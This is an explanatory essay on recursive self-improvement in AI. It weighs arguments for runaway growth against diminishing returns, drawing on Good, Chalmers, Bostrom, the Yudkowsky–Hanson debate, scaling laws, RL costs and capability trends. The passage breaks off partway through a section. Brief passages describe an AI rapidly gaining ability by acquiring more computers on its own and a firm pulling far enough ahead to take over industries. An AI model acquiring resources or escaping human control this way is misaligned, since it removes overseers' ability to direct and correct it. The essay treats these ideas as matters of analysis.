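# Diminishing Returns and Runaway Growth in Self-Improving AI

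## What do runaway growth and diminishing returns mean for AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does part or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965. It remained a thought experiment until AI companies began to use their own models for much of their programming and some of their research. Some researchers expect this to lead to runaway growth, in which each improvement helps produce the next and progress keeps getting faster. Others point to diminishing returns, in which each additional unit of money, computing or research produces less improvement than the one before.

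Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a new model, with some help from its current one. The new model is a better programmer and researcher, so it gives more help with its own successor. But the company has already made the easy improvements, and the remaining ones are harder to find. If the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty, the successor might take nine months. If the two cancel out, it takes twelve again, and if the difficulty outweighs the help, it might take fifteen. This interval, from one AI system to the successor it helps to build, is called the generation time. A shorter generation time doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can also release models more often and improve each of them less. The more important measure is how much ability improves per year.

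### How a company makes a new model

A narrow system does one kind of task, such as driving or playing chess. A general system does many kinds, possibly including AI research. Only a system that can do some AI research can help design its successor.

A general model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a very large network of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run the network over huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. The model's ability also depends on the data and on the algorithms, meaning the network's design and training method. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of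 Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Researchers can't work out on paper which changes to the recipe will help, so they test their ideas before committing to a final training run. These tests use experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent. Running a finished model takes inference compute, whether the model is answering a customer or working as a researcher inside the company. Research effort is the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute.

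*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. It also runs well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do, but it is much weaker at choosing goals.

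In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI divide the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this scheme to assess their own products. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of AI agents under the six headings. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did a good deal of troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports that in August Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI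 research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

The division into tasks matters because the tasks depend on one another, so one task can become a bottleneck for the rest. A bottleneck is an input that limits total output however much the other inputs grow. Anthropic ran into one when its engineers, with Claude's help, began submitting far more code than before and human reviewers could not keep up.

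### Four claims that often run together

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims, and they can easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Cunningham and colleagues try to clear this up with a set of definitions.

The weakest claim is that AI contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design better computers. The claim is true of AI, but on its own it implies very little about how fast AI will improve. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers take AI's current role in company research as a sign that full automation is coming. That forecast needs evidence beyond AI's current role.

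Full automation would mean that AI does all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different condition, "R&D automatability": AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The cost requirement matters because a model that matched a good researcher at a hundred times the salary would change little. The condition could be met long before full automation, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people in the work even after AI could do it. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. Company announcements may use the term in a different sense.

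Self-sustaining acceleration, commonly called "runaway growth", means that AI progress keeps getting faster even when people, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. A company would show it if, with staff and data centres held at today's level, its algorithmic efficiency grew by a larger percentage next year than it did this year. The acceleration does not have to last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until no room for improvement is left. For example, software that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

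The most extreme claim is that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, while Good, who coined the phrase, used it for runaway self-improvement generally. Whether accelerating growth meets the strict definition depends on how fast it accelerates. If ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, any number of doublings fits within twenty-four months, so ability goes to infinity by then. But if ability grows by 10 percent in one year, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the year after, and so on, growth speeds up indefinitely and ability is still finite on every date. No real machine reaches infinity, so the strict definition is best read as describing a curve that reality could follow only for a while.

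Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Good concluded that machines that design better machines would lead to an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues object that this may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck weakens the feedback loop. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that a runaway is near, expects that AI will eventually improve itself autonomously but still face diminishing returns.

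AI research could also speed up before it is fully automated. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, criticised Anthropic for overlooking, in a risk report, the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially while people were still doing part of it. Such a speed-up might or might not sustain itself, and it could be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improves much more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

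### How steeply returns can diminish

The phrase "diminishing returns" covers both mild cases and nearly hopeless ones. Naam ranks them by severity in his second essay on the subject. Many are power laws, in which output equals input raised to an exponent *a*, so doubling the output takes 2^(1/*a*) times the input. With an exponent of 1, output is proportional to input. Doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5, and 1,024 times with an exponent of 0.1.

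Logarithmic returns are weaker than power laws: multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the output. For example, every tenfold increase in computing might add five points to a test score. In still weaker cases, each multiplication adds less than the one before, and the output may level off at a ceiling. The table shows what each case implies if the input doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level.

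| Kind of return | Input needed to double the output | Output after ten doublings of input |
|---|---|---|
| More than proportional (exponent 1.5) | 1.6 times | 32,768 times |
| Proportional (exponent 1) | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 times | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times | 4 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 times |
| Logarithmic | Rises with each doubling: 2 times, then 4, then 16 | Ten equal steps up |
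| Flattening (each step half the one before) | Soon impossible | Just under two steps up |

Economists describe the same thing with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so an exponent of 0.5 means that one percent more input produces about half a percent more output. The most important elasticity for self-improving AI is the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Doubling efficiency takes twice the effort if *r* is 1 and four times the effort if *r* is 0.5. Whether a given *r* leads to runaway growth also depends on how much research effort each improvement in AI adds.

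### Gain per unit of input and gain per year

Returns can fall steeply while progress looks steady over time. Showing this with real numbers requires a measure of ability, and two are in common use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Its main weakness is that it depends on these tests, which quickly become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now reach top scores within months on tests that the designers expected to stay hard for years.

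A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best-known figures come from METR's test tasks. Epoch AI objects that these tasks omit much of what makes research difficult, such as juggling five projects at once with no clear measure of success.

Cunningham and colleagues put the slope of ECI against training compute at about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. In plainer terms, ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points. This is a logarithmic return, low on Naam's ladder. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, on an estimate the same authors cite (they warn that data since 2024 are scarce). Take 4.5-fold growth, start from one unit of compute, and leave better algorithms aside:

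| Year | Training compute | ECI points gained that year | Points per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 91 | 9.8 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 410 | 9.8 | 0.03 |

By the fourth year, a unit of compute yields about one ninetieth of the gain it did in the first, but the total yearly gain is unchanged. If the company instead added the same 3.5 units every year, its yearly gains would shrink from 9.8 points to 3.7 and then 2.4. If compute grew 4.5-fold, then sixfold, then eightfold, the gains would rise from 9.8 to 11.6 to 13.5 points, even though the curve of diminishing returns is the same. Cunningham and colleagues treat a tripling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a tripling of compute. They assume efficiency triples every year, which would add another 7 points annually to the gains from compute. They concede this is a simplification,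 because some algorithmic gains appear only in very large models.

So the steadiness comes from the growth of inputs, and that growth is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading companies two- to threefold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

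Whether returns are diminishing, however, depends on the scale used to measure output. Naam reports a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of time horizon. Combined with the slope above, this implies that doubling training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.9, which is close to a proportional return. Cunningham and colleagues use a third scale in their equations, the exponential of ECI, on which doubling compute multiplies capability about ninetyfold. None of these scales is the true one, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice doesn't matter for self-improvement once one measures how much a better model adds to the research that produces its successor.

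Growing inputs also make it harder to interpret any chart that bends upward. Anthropic reports that the time horizon of AI models now doubles about every four months, down from seven. But the numbers of people and chips grew over the same years, so the trend does not show that progress would accelerate without that growth. It is also unclear which inputs count as external. Better models earn more revenue, and revenue buys chips, so part of the growth in computing is a result of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in one of their models but leave it out of their main calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the loop through research.

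## Why have some thinkers expected self-improvement to run away and others expected it to stall?

The case for runaway self-improvement goes back to a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

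The conclusion goes further than the steps before it, which establish that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives an example of how improvement could level off. Suppose one generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good argued, but the series never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. If each generation were instead 10 percent better than the last, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the start.

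Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument as three premises:

1. People will create AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades. He bases the first premise partly on evolution. A process without foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Whether the second premise holds depends on the method engineers use. A program or training procedure usually leaves room for improvement, but a simulated copy of a human brain might not, because beyond some point improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original.

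The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and thinks an opponent's best hope is to show that it fails. A journal published responses to his paper from 27 commentators, and in his 2012 reply he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis.

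Chalmers's own reasons for accepting the thesis are fairly thin. He points out that only a modest difference in ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance. He expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain well over 10 percent. He adds that a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects even if returns did diminish. But the Turing example compares two people facing the same problem at the same time. It shows that better designers achieve much more, and leaves open whether the next problem is harder than the one Turing solved.

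Chalmers also concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, so he limits it to scales that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence reasonably well. For people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, he gives a second version, which requires only some ability, such as programming, that lets a system create others with proportionately more of it. That ability could then explode, but the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, would rise only to the extent that they correlate with it. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or the AI systems themselves might choose not to build the next generation.

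### Ability against difficulty

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort that goes into it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one. Improvement then speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance and slows down if recalcitrance grows faster.

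Small differences between how fast AI gets better at research and how fast further gains get harder have large effects because they compound. Suppose each AI generation is 50 percent better at research than the last, and the first takes twelve months to build. If the work needed for the next 50 percent gain rises by 25 percent each time, the tenth generation takes a little over two months. If the work rises by 50 percent each time, the tenth also takes twelve months. If it rises by 80 percent, the tenth takes more than five years.

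People who expect runaway growth, steady progress or a stall mostly agree that a better AI can do more research. They disagree about how fast the AI's ability rises compared with the difficulty of the next improvement. Bostrom's fraction can't settle this because it does little more than define recalcitrance, and someone still has to find out how large recalcitrance is. Cunningham and colleagues have since turned the comparison into a formal condition that researchers can check against data.

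### Reinvested thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did much to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", made the most forceful case that self-improvement would run away. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky expected one AI to get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours.

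In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky compares a bond investor who spends the interest, and so receives the same sum every year, with one who reinvests it and gets compound growth. He argues that humans have not made the most important reinvestment, which would be to use their gains to redesign the brain. Farming and science gave people more food, knowledge and tools, but the human brain has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. An AI could improve its equivalent of a brain. For instance, if it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could adopt that method and use it in all its later work.

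Yudkowsky acknowledges that a feedback loop of this kind can still fail. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer, can optimize its own code, but it gains perhaps 50 percent in speed once and then never improves again. He thinks such programs are too weak to find more improvements after the easy ones are gone. He concludes that a self-improving AI should either stop improving or improve very rapidly, because gradual progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

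Yudkowsky draws on human evolution to argue for runaway self-improvement. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, yet progress did not slow down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. It also did not require a vastly bigger brain, since the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size. Yudkowsky infers that the search for better brain designs met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He reasons that if natural selection could keep making progress under constant pressure and without foresight, an intelligent designer that became more capable with each success should accelerate.

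The inference depends on how returns behave when an engineer does the designing and starts from the human level, which we can't learn from the fossil record. Yudkowsky acknowledges that deliberate redesign might face diminishing returns where evolution did not, though he considers this unlikely.

Phil Goetz, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, thought self-improving AI was quite likely to face diminishing returns. He argued that knowledge feeds on itself only as long as researchers keep spreading into new fields. Those who stay in one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially growing resources to maintain constant output. He thought an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be in the same position. Goetz also suspected a selection effect in the evidence from evolution. Conditions may have happened to favour intelligence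 for a while, and only the species that benefited is able to observe that they did.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what could hold an AI back, other than a law of diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Governments and bureaucracies slow human economies, but he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI would not share. His reply leaves most of Goetz's objection unanswered, because he was drawing mainly on the history of brains and Goetz was talking about research.

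Self-improvement can also follow more paths between flatlining and exploding than Yudkowsky allows. If a system's yearly gain is proportional to the square root of its ability, and it starts with an ability of 1 and a gain of 1 a year, its ability reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty. Its percentage growth keeps falling, so it does not run away, but it does not flatten out either. The choice between the two extremes also applies only to an AI that improves itself unaided. A company that keeps adding people and chips can make steady progress under many laws of diminishing returns.

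In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the question as open and proposes that each side write down the returns it expects. He illustrates the threshold for runaway growth with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. The doubling took minutes because some of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. Had they all emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay before each return as well as on the size of the return.

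Yudkowsky uses the reactor to sort the possible outcomes, though he stresses that uranium is not intelligent and that the reactor proves nothing about AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic: an AI invests a million units of thought, gets back about 14, and gains almost nothing more by investing those 14 too. Millions of geniuses would then achieve only slightly more than one genius would. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough for the economy to keep growing exponentially, with AI gradually taking over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI finds large gains that it can use at once, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

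### Small improvements from many people

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson did not expect a stall. He had predicted that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year, far faster than today, but he doubted that a single AI or a small team could get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements to itself until it is so far ahead that it can take over most industries. He thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If having the right insights early and in one place were enough for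 rapid improvement, this team should have improved rapidly. Yet it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post he compares a mind to a city. Nobody has a deep theory of why New York works, he argues, and a city works by getting many interdependent details right, so a planner starting from scratch could not produce one vastly better than all others. He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

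Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because the tools improved but the brains of the people using them did not. Hanson was not persuaded that this made AI a special case. One kind of growth had opened up new kinds earlier in history too, and he thought the main question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that redesigns itself. Engelbart's failure is evidence against the idea that a few brilliant insights are enough. It is weaker evidence against runaway improvement at a company whose AI systems could produce thousands of small insights themselves. Producing those insights would depend on whether many similar systems can do the work of a varied community.

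### Harder problems and growing resources

Other sceptics argue that the work itself gets harder. In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, an effect Allen called the "complexity brake". They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast superhuman AI by 2045.

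According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Allen argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. In his view, to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, which he thought unlikely.

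AI companies have since made most of their progress by training networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain, so the neuroscience part of Allen's case has lost much of its force. But the brake could also apply to AI research, since a training process may become harder to improve as it grows more complicated. Researchers would have to measure whether it does, and Allen's general principle doesn't specify how quickly the difficulty rises.

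François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and a culture, he wrote, and most of what people can do comes from the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. He concluded that making one brain more powerful would soon run into limits set by its surroundings. The obvious reply is that an AI already learns from much of what people have written and works with the tools they have made. Chollet's point still applies to knowledge that nobody has yet, which an AI would have to get from experiments, as people do.

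Chollet also argued from the history of science. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. Yet in his judgement it has progressed at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists and their funding have grown exponentially. If he is right, each step has taken far more people and money than the one before.

The usual reply, which Yudkowsky had already made, is that human scientists could never use their discoveries to speed up their own neurons or enlarge their own brains. A more practical reply is that the number of human scientists grew for reasons largely outside science, such as population and public funding. If AI can do research, better AI adds to the research workforce directly. Chollet's history would then still give an idea of how fast research gets harder, but not of how fast the workforce can grow in response.

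### Losses inside an AI company

By 2026, critics could argue from experience with AI systems that were already helping to build their successors. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that this help is real. He says a runaway requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

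Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error rate on unseen text. But a model with a lower error rate isn't necessarily more useful, and the best researchers are valuable because they get many ideas to work together. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that prepares a model for use after its main training, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also remembers that AutoML, software that searched for better model designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

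This is a practical version of Chalmers's question about which abilities rise together. An AI could become superb at tuning a training run and remain mediocre at deciding what to train. Lambert's experience is good evidence about the systems he has used but weaker evidence about their successors, and he himself expects models to move on from writing low-level code to choosing a network's design.

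He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also alike, so they tend to come up with similar solutions. Salvaggio (2026) also warns in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that systems with the same training converge on the same ideas.

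Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If part of a job can't be divided among workers, that part limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose one person has to do a tenth of the work in a research project. Ten agents sharing the rest would make the project 5.3 times as fast, and a hundred would make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents could make it more than ten times as fast.

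Lambert also thinks company politics will slow self-improvement a little. Large experiments are expensive, and he doubts that executives will give AI systems full control over billions of dollars of computing.

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speed-up only if the human share of the work stays fixed. If that share shrank from a tenth of the project to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up would rise from ten times to a hundred. So Lambert's forecast depends on how quickly AI takes over the judgement and supervision that people still provide.

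## Does each generation of AI bring smaller gains?

Much of the evidence for diminishing returns in AI comes from experiments that AI companies ran to plan their training. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

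For each model, the team measured the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text it had not seen. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss fell smoothly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, as long as the model and the data grew along with the compute. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. It allowed companies to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before they paid to train it.

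If loss is proportional to 1/C^*a*, where C is compute, then halving the loss takes 2^(1/*a*) times as much compute, by the rule for power laws given earlier. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much, and doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent.

A law of this form can't hold all the way down, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor:

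L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, and the other two terms are the reducible error, which larger models and more data can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points higher than Gopher. Part of the compute that progress had seemed to require was therefore due to a poor split between parameters and data.

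The fitted numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. If a company divides its compute optimally between parameters and data, the two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β), of about 0.18. Halving the reducible error then takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 88 times under the original team's unrounded values.

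The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would lower the loss to 1.90, raising the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token from about 14 percent to 15 percent.

Fits like these apply to the range of models researchers have tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experiments produce different slopes. The laws also describe how well a model predicts text, so they don't show how much a slightly lower loss improves its programming or research.

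### Paying more for each step

The philosopher Toby Ord has done the most to draw attention to how steeply these returns diminish. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the straight lines on AI companies' charts usually hide enormous increases in compute, because the compute axis is logarithmic. One chart from Kaplan and colleagues shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies had paid for that halving, but that the next would take another millionfold increase in compute.

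He makes a similar point about OpenAI's products. GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 noticeably better than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times the training compute of the one before. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step, but he thinks the problem remains because each step still needs many times as much as the last.

The figure of a million depends on counting the whole loss as error. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the floor. Halving the reducible part takes 49 times the compute, which is a lot but far less than a million times. Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. A floor would also produce that kind of bend, as models approached the limit of what can be predicted.

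Ord calls AI progress impressive per year but unimpressive per unit of resources, and he thinks the practical value of a model may grow much faster than its technical scores. Companies could afford the steep price for a while because they started from small budgets.

### The wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators took these reports as evidence that progress in AI had stalled.

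OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model at the time, but it scored below o3-mini, a much cheaper model to use, on tests of mathematics and science. o3-mini was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train such models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the reports about Orion. With reasoning models, OpenAI could improve results in two new ways, by doing more RL and by letting the model think for longer.

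Ord accepts that pre-training had stalled and that reasoning models kept progress going. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he asks how long they can do so. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, moving from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o1's successor, o3, roughly fits this.

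He then estimates what RL would have to cost to match a full step from one GPT generation to the next:

- Each early generation took about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before.
- By two outside estimates, getting the same gain from inference takes about 1,000 times the compute.
- RL needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference, which makes 1,000,000 times.

RL was still cheap to scale up at first because companies had been spending so little on it. In Ord's example, o1's RL added 1 percent to the cost of pre-training, so using ten times as much RL for o3 would have raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4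 already cost as much as pre-training in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5. After that, he thought companies would have to rely mainly on longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much anyone can infer from these charts, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. At least for RL, this counts against Ord's view that algorithmic progress only reduces the compute needed at the start.

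### Steady gains from fast-growing inputs

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, show that yearly gains have grown. If AI progress had stalled in 2024, or if the reasoning models had only briefly delayed a slowdown, those gains should have shrunk by now.

| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the model above |
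|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

A rate calculated from two models is noisy, and Epoch AI puts the overall trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. But neither figure is compatible with progress having stalled. The 2024 reports seem to have been right that one method had started to disappoint, but wrong as a forecast for AI as a whole. The gains since October 2025 are also larger than Ord's essay would suggest. We can't tell where he went wrong, if he did, because companies don't disclose how much of each gain comes from pre-training, RL, longer thinking or better algorithms.

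Inputs grew quickly over the same years. On the estimates given earlier, training compute, the stock of AI chips and staff at the leading companies have all at least doubled every year. Spending has grown more slowly in percentage terms, but from a large base. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77 percent more than in 2025.

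These inputs are enough to account for the gains. The earlier calculation, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues, gave about 17 ECI points a year from compute and better algorithms together, which is close to the recent rate. This check is loose, because the slope it uses comes from past models. Still, the scores look like what we would expect from steeply diminishing returns and exponentially growing inputs. They show no sign of extra acceleration from AI improving itself, although some of the yearly improvement in algorithms may already come from AI's help.

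### Small gains per step, longer tasks

An index of test scores may understate what a small improvement is worth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that slightly better accuracy on each step of a job can greatly lengthen the jobs a model can finish. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model completes each one correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. The longest task the model can complete with success rate *s* is therefore

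H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

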